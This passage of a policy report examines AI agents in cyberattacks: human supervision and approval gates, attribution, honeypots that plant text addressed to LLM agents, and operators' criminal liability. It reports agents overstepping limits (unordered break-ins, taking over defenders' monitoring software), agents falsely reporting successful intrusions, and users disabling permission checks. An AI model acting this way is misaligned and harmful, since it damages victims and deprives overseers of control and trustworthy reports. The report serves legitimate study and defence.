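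Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. If they had reviewed the commands the check let through and behaved the same way, they would have raised the total blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claim, that the new mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

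People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier research and found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Supervising many agents at once creates these conditions, because each agent competes with the others for the supervisor's attention.

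In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how far people follow an AI's advice on a military identification task, using a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with almost no knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. This was a survey experiment on the general public, so it doesn't show how a trained operator would treat an agent she uses every day. But it suggests that a short introductory course might make an operator trust an agent more without making her better at spotting errors.

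The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a third problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then get little practice at the work they must take over in an emergency. Her argument was about industrial control rooms and did not rest on any one experiment, but Hawley saw the same problem in air defence, where operators who had been watching the automation were slower to detect trouble and took longer to regain control. ShinyHunters affiliates may often not have understood the networks their agents were in, and those who didn't would have had the same difficulty if they had tried to step in.

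### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although the crews could override the system. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond closely to having a person in the loop and on the loop, respectively.

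On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single failure was to blame. Among the factors he mentioned was the failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly (Caplin, 2004). The battery was also operating in "autonomous mode" because of its communications suite, according to FlightGlobal (2004). This seems to mean that the battery had a crew but lacked its usual links to other units.

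The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Accounts differ on whether the crew gave the order to fire. The British summary refers to the crew "firing", which suggests they did, whereas Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Hesitating would have saved the Tornado if the system needed the crew's approval to fire, but the aircraft would still have been shot down if the system fired unless they objected.

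Commanders then improvised an approval gate. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. Similarly, when an operator approves an AI agent's next phase, the agent's settings can turn that approval into permission for something the operator didn't intend.

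These were two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, or 18 per cent, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The crews were searching for very rare threats among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. A system that misread one sortie in a thousand would produce 41 false alarms for those nine attacks. A person watching for one dangerous command among thousands of ordinary ones has much the same problem.

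The case doesn't separate the effects of automation from those of poor preparation. Hawley found that crews practised rote drills, that inexperienced people held key positions, and that training never covered classification errors that tests had already revealed. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but the warning proved right, which counts in his favour. He also doesn't want people to approve every shot, because operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles and let some through.

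### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide far more data than air defence does, though nearly all the data cited here comes from one company's customers. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but the high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the commands were fine. Users who reject a plan may have spotted a danger, or they may just want a different design. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan they can understand than with a stream of small technical requests.

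Many users have also weakened or disabled their approval gates. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval gate may well have stopped working six months after a deployer installs it.

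Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to active monitoring, which this report calls moving from in the loop to on the loop.

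That seems plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by complaints that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons was plainly about danger, though some of the corrections may have been. On-the-loop supervision depends on the person watching an agent noticing harmful actions in time, and neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how often that happens.

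Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

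Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's public API, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks such as finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic could see only individual actions in this data and relied on Claude to classify them, so it may have missed human reviews that took place elsewhere.

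### Is there time to step in?

A supervisor on the loop has a real chance to prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

If the agent strays into the supplier's network and starts deleting records 30 seconds later, an engineer who looks at the feed every five minutes will usually see the first sign after the records are gone, so a faster stop button won't help her. If the agent is instead copying a large database over two hours, she has plenty of time, provided she is watching only that agent.

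If she instead supervises 25 agents and checks each one every four hours, a mistake made at a random time goes unseen for two hours on average. About half the time, the two-hour copy is complete before she returns. She then needs more time to understand what she is looking at. She has the same authority and stop button as before, but much of what the agents do is already finished when she reads about it.

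Some measures help supervisors without requiring them to watch more closely. Better alarms can help them notice a problem sooner, and clearer records can help them understand it faster. Backups give them more time to respond, because a deletion can still be reversed the next day.

An approval gate removes the time limit, but the supervisor must still be able to judge the request. The Patriot director and most of Anthropic's testers failed at approval gates, and more time would not necessarily have helped them. The supervisor needs to know what will happen if she approves, and she needs few enough requests to take each one seriously.

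The engineer may be able to review every irreversible action carefully. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, a network test of 2,000 actions would contain 16 irreversible ones. The engineer could spend ten minutes on each in under three hours, which is much more realistic than reviewing all 2,000 quickly. Security testing probably involves more irreversible actions than average, however, and the deployer would have to identify them beforehand, which is the hard part.

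The answer can also differ between steps of the same operation. GTG-1002's operators could have prevented a break-in by not answering the request to exploit a weakness, and they had as long as they liked to decide. In the database theft, the agent created a hidden account before anyone reviewed its work. Unless someone was watching at that moment, the operators' only real chance to prevent that step came earlier, when they wrote the instructions or let the agent in.

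## Does automation make the attacker harder to identify?

Investigators rarely identify an attacker from a single clue. They look for code and servers that the attacker has used before, the hours when somebody was working, the language of comments in the code, and typing habits, such as a command that one person always mistypes. They also consider who would want to attack these victims. Governments can also use intercepted messages and informants.

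In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, pick out three clues from the indictment: a password-stealing routine, disk-wiping code from the same group's earlier attacks, and servers that overlapped with those in a 2016 break-in at the World Anti-Doping Agency. No single clue would have been enough to identify the attackers. The password-stealing routine was especially weak evidence because it came from Mimikatz, a free tool that many attackers use.

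Investigators may be trying to identify the machine (the computers and software that carried out the attack), the operator who set the task, or the sponsor who ordered or paid for the attack. Malik and colleagues make similar distinctions for attacks by states, and stress that a finding at one level doesn't establish one at the next.

### Which traces weaken?

When an agent does the work, some of these clues become scarcer on the victim's machines, but most of them survive somewhere.

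| Trace | What an agent changes | Where a person may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It uses public tools or writes new code for each job | Private tools the group already has |
| Servers | Little | Rentals, payments and reuse |
| Working hours | It can act at any hour | Times of orders and approvals |
| Language | It writes fluently in many languages | The operator's own instructions |
| Keyboard habits | The model's habits replace the person's | Steps the person does by hand |
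| Choice of targets | Little, unless the agent chooses them | The target list |
| Intelligence sources | A smaller team means fewer people to overhear | Whoever gives the orders and pays |

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested how far agents blur the differences between hacking groups. They told agents to imitate five well-known groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and ran 20 attacks on two practice networks, each with an AI defender. All the attackers used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on the easier network, they also took over the defenders' own monitoring software, a step that no group's profile called for. Methods typical of a particular group appeared only later, in attacks that got deep into a network.

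In those deeper attacks, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used also appeared in MITRE's profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with the right model could now pass for a state's hackers, which would undermine attribution based on technique.

The experiment supports a weaker claim. The profiles include many techniques that most attackers use, so a 70 per cent match could be a coincidence. Ruling that out would require comparing each attack with the other four groups' profiles. The agents also shared one model, one software framework and the same two networks, which contained working passwords left for them to find, so similar moves are unsurprising. None of them built custom malware or encrypted the channels they used to control machines, which is where an investigator would look for a group's own work.

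Attribution has also survived the loss of distinctive techniques before. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, the attackers mostly used tools already present on the victims' systems. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence as weak, but the US cybersecurity agency still attributed the campaign to China. (They also call the campaign AI-driven, which is doubtful.)

### The agent that exposed its operator

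In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders to an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 reconstructed only one session and found no human input in it after the initial task. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code, gave up on one product when its attempts failed, and picked another.

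The agent also exposed its operator by starting a file server in the operator's home directory while carrying out a Telegram command. This put the whole workspace on the open internet, including target lists, keys for AI services, the history of typed commands and logs of the agent's own sessions. The operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders of attack code after using them. Unit 42 could read the agent's reasons for dropping one target and choosing the next, which few human intruders write down.

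The logs showed which model and framework the attacker used, but Unit 42 relied on more traditional evidence to learn about the attacker. Their public projects on GitHub, a software-sharing site, supported Unit 42's conclusion that they were an opportunist in the city of Zhuhai who called themselves a security researcher.

An investigator who saw only the agent's targets would have learned little about what the attacker wanted, because the agent attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately. None of its attempts succeeded. The targets the attacker chose personally were more informative. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and spent several days on a Malaysian government body.

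Agents' records can also be hard to use. *AgentTracer* (2026) compared ways of reconstructing 100 attacks in which hidden instructions had hijacked an agent. The attacks averaged only four tool calls each, yet general-purpose agents that read the raw logs struggled to connect the steps and leave out unrelated ones. A campaign with thousands of requests would presumably be much harder to reconstruct. Agents also invent results, as Claude did for GTG-1002, so an investigator who reads in an agent's notes that it broke into a server still has to check the server.

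### The developer as witness

If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every prompt. It may also have account details, payment records, network addresses and the time of each message. This is how Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's approvals in such detail. Its operators may have made as many as 180 decisions, and each would have left a timed message. Even a fraction of these messages might reveal the operators' working hours, although the agents could run all night.

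The attacker can't delete the records that the AI developer keeps. The attacker in Unit 42's case had set Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to limit what it stored, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations from the exposed server. But the setting had no effect on the records in OpenAI's safety systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believed was linked to the campaign.

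The private company that sold the attacker the service may therefore have the best evidence of an attack, and outsiders may be unable to check its conclusions. Anthropic, for example, published no indicators for GTG-1002. A developer has some good reasons to withhold prompts, including its customers' privacy and the risk of teaching other attackers, but it also has an interest in protecting its product's reputation. A developer can also hold the records of an attack without noticing it. OpenAI traced the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

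Investigators may not be able to get the records. The attacker Unit 42 described used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so DeepSeek may well have logs, but Unit 42 doesn't mention any help from the company. The attacker reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, which puts another company between the attacker and the developers of those tools.

If the attacker runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own machines, no developer sees the prompts. Such a model may also refuse little. For an experiment with 2,400 simulated attackers, *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) used a version of Meta's Llama with its tendency to refuse removed. The agents may still write detailed logs, but the police have to seize the machines before the attacker wipes them.

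### Can defenders recognise an agent by its behaviour?

Defenders can watch what an intruder does even if they can't see the attacker's model. One way is to set up a honeypot, a decoy system with no real users, so anyone who breaks in is suspect.

For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran decoys on ten internet addresses for about three months. They planted text that asked any language model reading it to do something odd, such as enter a command containing the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script wouldn't understand the request, and a person would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most scripts were just as fast, so timing alone couldn't separate them from agents.

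Of 8,130,731 interactions, eight may have come from AI agents, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since the replies often took more than ten seconds, but the method also missed any agent that ignored the planted text. The results date from January 2025, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are now.

Planted text has also become less useful. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) used planted text to ask agents running on five models which model they were, and got no true answer in 30 runs. The agents recognised the trick, and many then suspected a decoy.

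Pasquini and colleagues had more success with a decoy that requires the agent to provide written information before receiving fake passwords. The agent has to name its model, as if this were a routine part of connecting, and write short documents such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. In the same comparison, the agent named its model correctly in 14 of 15 runs with this decoy.

The main experiment used 15 models and seven kinds of attack task. The name the agent gave identified the right model in 88 per cent of runs on one decoy and 90 per cent on another. A program that compared the agent's writing with samples from each model was right in 45 and 54 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Using the name when it looked genuine and the writing otherwise identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, even for kinds of task that were missing from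 the samples.

In a smaller test with six of the models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name. Most did, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The agents' writing still identified the right model in 77 per cent of runs. Another decoy was used to identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from side effects such as how the harness handled a slow reply. This identified the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

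The researchers supplied all these attackers themselves. Pasquini and colleagues have since caught a few real attackers, but not enough to measure accuracy. Decoys also become less effective as attackers learn about them. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies compare a network with decoys to an equally well-protected network without them, so it is unclear how much the decoys contribute.

Even a perfect result only identifies a product that many people use. Suppose 600,000 people are spread evenly over the 60 combinations of 15 models and four harnesses. Identifying the combination still leaves 10,000 suspects. But it may tell investigators which developer to ask, and the decoy has recorded sentences that the agent wrote at a known time. The developer could in principle search its logs for those sentences and find the account. If the model ran on the attacker's own machine, investigators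 would be left with the 10,000 suspects.

### Agent identifiers and traceable accounts

Some researchers and policymakers would rather have agents identify themselves. Each agent would carry an identifier that other systems can read, like a number plate, with a digital signature that makes it hard to forge. The deployer would keep the link between the identifier and a person, and disclose it only when the law required it. A related idea is traceable accounts, where developers would check who their customers are before giving them access to powerful agents, as banks do, and keep records that connect each agent to an account.

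Agent identifiers could work well for lawful users. When the freight company's agent strayed into the supplier's warehouse system, the supplier had to trace a rented server. If the agent had carried an identifier, the supplier could have phoned the freight company within minutes.

The privacy objection is that a permanent identifier would let websites follow an agent, and therefore its user, from one site to the next. Thieves and governments would also want records that link agents to named people. Websites may already be able to do some of this tracking. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) set up a test site to tell web agents apart by their connections and browsing, and *Known By Their Actions* (2026) treats a website that does this as the adversary. Agents could use a different identifier on each site, but that would make it harder for investigators to connect one agent's attacks on several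 victims.

Attackers can also opt out of identification. The attacker Unit 42 described had turned on settings in both Claude Code and Codex that were meant to hinder attribution. A signature can stop attackers from forging somebody else's identifier, but it can't make them send one. A website could turn away agents without identifiers, but intruders don't rely on being given access. Even a traceable account may lead to an innocent customer if the attacker stole it. Identifiers are therefore likely to help most with accidents and careless operators. Account checks could help in more cases, because they also affect criminals who want the best commercial models.

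### From the machine to the sponsor

How much of an attack is automated matters differently at each level of attribution. For finding the machine, the relevant measure is the share of actions taken by agents. In GTG-1002 that share was probably more than 99 per cent, so nearly everything in a victim's records would reflect patterns typical of a model and its framework. Those patterns may make the software easier to recognise but reveal less about the people using it.

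How easily the operator can be found depends on how often they stepped in and where their messages went. An operator who approves every phase through a commercial service leaves its developer a timestamped record of each decision. One who gives only a single order leaves far less evidence, but still needs a computer, a way to send the order and somewhere to receive the results.

Automation has less direct effect on identifying an attack's sponsor, because orders and payments still pass between people. The Sino-European Expert Working Group warns that automated systems can obscure human involvement, but the sponsor may be identifiable even when an agent hides who performed a step.

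Automation makes the size of a campaign a poorer guide to who ran it. A large and skilful campaign used to suggest a state, because few others could staff one, but one activist ran the whole of GTG-50029. How attackers use stolen data is still informative. GTG-1002's agents sorted records by their intelligence value, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams, which fits a spy service better than a thief.

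That is still circumstantial evidence. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, even tracing an attack to a government's own network is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. Investigators still need an informant, an intercepted order or a payment trail, and an agent's logs probably won't contain such evidence unless the operator pasted the orders into a prompt.

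## Can an operator be convicted for steps the agent chose?

Identifying the operator doesn't prove that the operator committed a crime. Most serious crimes require both conduct and a fault element. The conduct is what the defendant did or caused, such as getting into somebody else's computer. The fault element is the state of mind that must accompany it, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. If a website mixes up two logins and a customer gets into a stranger's account as a result, the fault element is missing. Someone who plans a break-in but never tries to carry it out has the intention but not the conduct.

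An agent can carry out the acts of a crime, such as logging in, copying files and deleting them, but it can't have a guilty mind, because the law currently treats software as property and not as a person. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that a human had the guilty mind and connect that person to what the agent did. A line in the agent's log such as "I will now use the stolen password" is evidence of the operator's intention only if the operator asked for the step, or read about it and let it go ahead.

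### Tools, innocent agents and accomplices

The simplest way to hold an operator responsible for the agent's steps is to treat the agent as a tool. Someone who steers a remote-controlled digger through a shop window has broken the window himself. The same reasoning works for programs that run unattended. In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He hadn't chosen each machine, but a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

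If an agent seems too independent to be a tool, a prosecutor could try the doctrine of innocent agency. An innocent agent is a person who carries out a crime for somebody else without the fault element. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, while his wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

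The doctrine of innocent agency developed around human go-betweens, so it may not extend to software. That probably matters little, because the operator is the perpetrator whether the AI agent is enough like a person to be an innocent go-between or is only a tool. US federal law also has a broader rule, under which anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty if the act would have been a crime had they done it themselves. On a plain reading, the rule does not require a human to perform the act.

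Attempt liability also doesn't require a second person. It covers an operator whose agent tries to break in and fails, or falsely reports that it succeeded, as Claude sometimes did for GTG-1002.

Conspiracy is less useful because it requires an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime. The members of a hacking group can conspire with one another, but an activist working alone, as in GTG-50029, can't conspire with software. Accomplice liability has a similar problem, because an accomplice helps or encourages another person's crime. A lone operator fits neither description well, although Krook suggests that a user who orders an AI to commit a crime would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. A prosecutor would do better to charge a lone operator as the perpetrator.

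Recklessness is a fault element rather than a way of connecting two actors. A person is reckless if he knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it. Recklessness can help to convict operators, who often know that their agents might misbehave, but only of crimes for which recklessness is enough.

### The two hacking statutes

Under the most general offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorization, or beyond the access he has, and obtain information. The Act also has three offences for causing damage. The most serious requires intent to cause the damage. The other two require intentional access without authorization, but one also requires recklessness about the damage, while the other requires no fault about it.

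Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to gain access or intend to target any particular computer or data. An operator who orders an agent to break in causes a computer to perform a function by sending the order, so he has arguably committed the offence before the agent chooses its first step.

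Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair, or are intended to impair, a computer or its data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised.

### One break-in, four ways of running it

Suppose the sales manager of a rival haulier ends up with the freight company's customer list. In every version, an agent takes 2,000 actions, including breaking into the customer database. The versions differ in what the sales manager decided.

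| What the sales manager does | His decisions | Did he intend a break-in? | Guilty of unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | 2,000 | Yes, the approvals show it | Yes |
| Approves the start of each phase | 4 | Yes, he approved the break-in phase | Yes |
| Orders the theft and goes home | 1 | Yes, the order shows it | Yes |
| Orders lawful research and goes home | 1 | No | Probably not |

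The answers are the same under both statutes. An operator who approves only the phases, as GTG-1002's operators did, never sees most of the commands, but he doesn't need to, just as a burglar who sends an accomplice to open a door doesn't need to know which tool the accomplice will use. If the operator orders the theft and goes home, he knows even less about how the agent does it, but his order still shows that he wanted somebody else's data without permission. His guilt is the same in all three versions, even though human decisions fall from one per action to one per 2,000 actions.

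An operator who gives a single instruction leaves less evidence than one who gives two thousand approvals, which are hard to explain innocently. The instruction may also be ambiguous. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they were security testers, and a real tester would write much the same thing. A prosecutor might then need evidence beyond the prompt to prove that the target never agreed to a test and that the defendant knew it.

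In the lawful version, the sales manager asks the agent to use public sources to list companies that might need a haulier. The agent finds a password in a public file and uses it to log in to the freight company's database. The manager made one decision, as he did when he ordered the theft, but this one was not criminal. If the agent had asked whether to use the password and he had said yes, he would be as guilty as the man who approves each step. Automation is decisive here because the agent alone made the choice that turned lawful research into a break-in.

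### Can knowing about the risk replace intention?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a real case in which no one ordered a crime, although their task was a hacking test rather than market research. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal commentary, suggests that a company which deliberately disables safeguards and leaves an agent connected to outside networks could face liability under the US offence of recklessly causing damage. That risk is limited because recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor still has to prove that someone intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, and that intent is missing here.

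Another commentary on Mondaq points to wilful blindness. US courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If the sales manager's agent had already broken into two competitors' systems and he responded by switching off its logs and running it again, he would have trouble claiming ignorance. It is less clear that wilful blindness can prove intent to access a computer, because intent requires more than knowing that access might happen.

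If the sales manager is on the loop, watching the feed when the agent logs in, he might be guilty of a crime for failing to stop it. Krook notes that the common law is reluctant to punish omissions, but cites a 1907 English case that held a car's owner responsible for dangerous driving because he sat beside the driver and could have stopped it. Krook doubts that this helps against developers, who aren't in the passenger seat. An operator with a live feed and a stop button is much closer to the car owner's position.

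But the car case assumes a human driver, so *R v Miller* (1983) may be a better precedent. A squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a danger he had created. An operator who starts an agent and then watches it break in has also created the danger. This reasoning is untested for hacking offences, and it could apply only once the operator understood what he was seeing. The freight company's engineer, who didn't recognise the line that recorded the deletion of the supplier's files, would not be guilty on this basis. If an operator understands and tells the agent to continue, prosecutors don't need *Miller*, because he has given a criminal order.

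### Amazon v. Perplexity

A civil case about online shopping has produced the most important ruling so far on who "accesses" a computer through an agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban because it found Amazon unlikely to win under either law.

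The judges' reasoning depended on how the assistant worked. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and received instructions in return, but only the browser communicated with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant". The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they took to mean a person. However advanced the assistant was, they considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

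This undermines an attacker's argument that the agent did the accessing. The ruling is civil and preliminary, but the same statutory wording applies in criminal trials. The judges relied on that fact when they invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

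The judges protected users from one kind of liability by deciding that users were the ones doing the accessing, which creates some tension. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A shopper with a valid account is in a much better position than a hacker with a stolen password, but the ruling doesn't settle how far Amazon could restrict the shopper's use of an agent. The judges noted only that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

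The ruling also doesn't resolve the lawful version of the customer-list case. Even if a court decided that the sales manager had accessed the database through his agent, it would still have to find that he did so intentionally. Stockopedia reports that one judge asked at the appeal hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court didn't have to answer, because Comet's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon. It also observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) suggests that the analysis could change for agents that need less direction from the user, or that connect to a website directly instead of through the user's device. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the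 court turned down a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place.

Criminal courts have given even less guidance. According to the Mondaq commentary on wilful blindness, written before the August ruling, there was no known case on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by agents. The Indian Express later cited law firms saying that no court had considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

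If prosecutors can prove that an operator wanted a break-in, the agent's part in it shouldn't be much of a defence. There are plenty of potential defendants. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one, and *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that another broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies in October. Finding and arresting them may be harder than convicting them.

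### What if the agent goes beyond the plan?

Even when an operator's goal is plainly criminal, the agent may take further criminal steps that he did not order. Suppose the sales manager tells the agent to steal the freight company's customer list, and it also breaks into the supplier's network and wipes a server.

Criminal law has rules on whether a defendant is liable when a partner departs from their common plan. Krook applies an English test of whether the defendant foresaw the further crime as a possible outcome, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). An accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. Anyone who has used an AI agent for a month can foresee that it might do something unwanted, so the old test would have made operators guilty of many crimes they never intended. US federal courts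 are stricter with conspirators, who can be guilty of any reasonably foreseeable crime that another member commits to further the plan.

All these rules concern human partners. A court could borrow them for agents, but it may be simpler to treat the operator as the perpetrator and ask how much his own intention covered. If he told the agent to steal from any haulier with a weak password, every such haulier it picks is within the plan. The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave vague orders like this. Such orders tend to widen an operator's guilt, because he can't easily claim that a victim was outside the plan, even if he had never heard of it.

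If the sales manager named only the freight company, he is guilty of that break-in, but his guilt for the break-in at the supplier is harder to establish. A prosecutor might argue that his criminal intention carries over from the intended victim to the actual one. In the case of the poisoned apple, Saunders was guilty of murdering his child on this reasoning, though he had meant to kill his wife. His friend Archer, who had helped him plan the poisoning, was not guilty as an accessory to the child's murder, because he had agreed only to the wife's. Courts might hesitate to carry an intention from one company's computers to another's, particularly if the operator had told the agent to stay away from the second company.

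The wiped server raises the question of unforeseen damage, which also came up in the Morris case. Morris had tried to limit how often his worm copied itself onto machines that already had it, but he misjudged the rate, and computers around the country crashed. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the least serious one still requires no fault about the damage. An intruder in the United States can therefore be convicted for damage he didn't foresee if his agent causes it on a computer he meant it to enter.

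To convict an operator under section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a prosecutor has to prove that he was at least reckless about the impairment. That would be fairly easy if he had seen the agent wipe something on an earlier job, and hard if this was the agent's first mistake. He could still be guilty under section 1, but the maximum sentence there is two years, compared with ten under section 3. Approval gates could even help him, because if the agent described a command as copying the data and the command erased it, his approval is evidence that he meant to copy it.

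### Proposals to change the law

Krook concludes that criminal law has a responsibility gap, after considering four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and any people the agent hires) in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten and isn't liable in nine. This count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which current law can't convict in any scenario. The number of scenarios in which nobody is liable is a better measure. The clearest such scenario is the one in which the user had a lawful goal and the people the agent hired didn't know about the crime.

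One of Krook's remedies is strict liability, meaning guilt without a fault element, for operators who run into well-known risks. Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper is liable under the UK's Animals Act 1971 if it escapes and hurts someone. The main objection is that courts could convict people who did nothing blameworthy. The freight company's engineer could get a criminal record because her agent followed a connection she didn't know existed. Krook accepts that if agents misbehave rarely and at random, an operator may have no way of knowing that hers is dangerous. Restricting the offence to well-known risks helps, but also brings it close to ordinary negligence. The Animals Act also only makes keepers pay compensation, which is much easier to justify without fault than a conviction.

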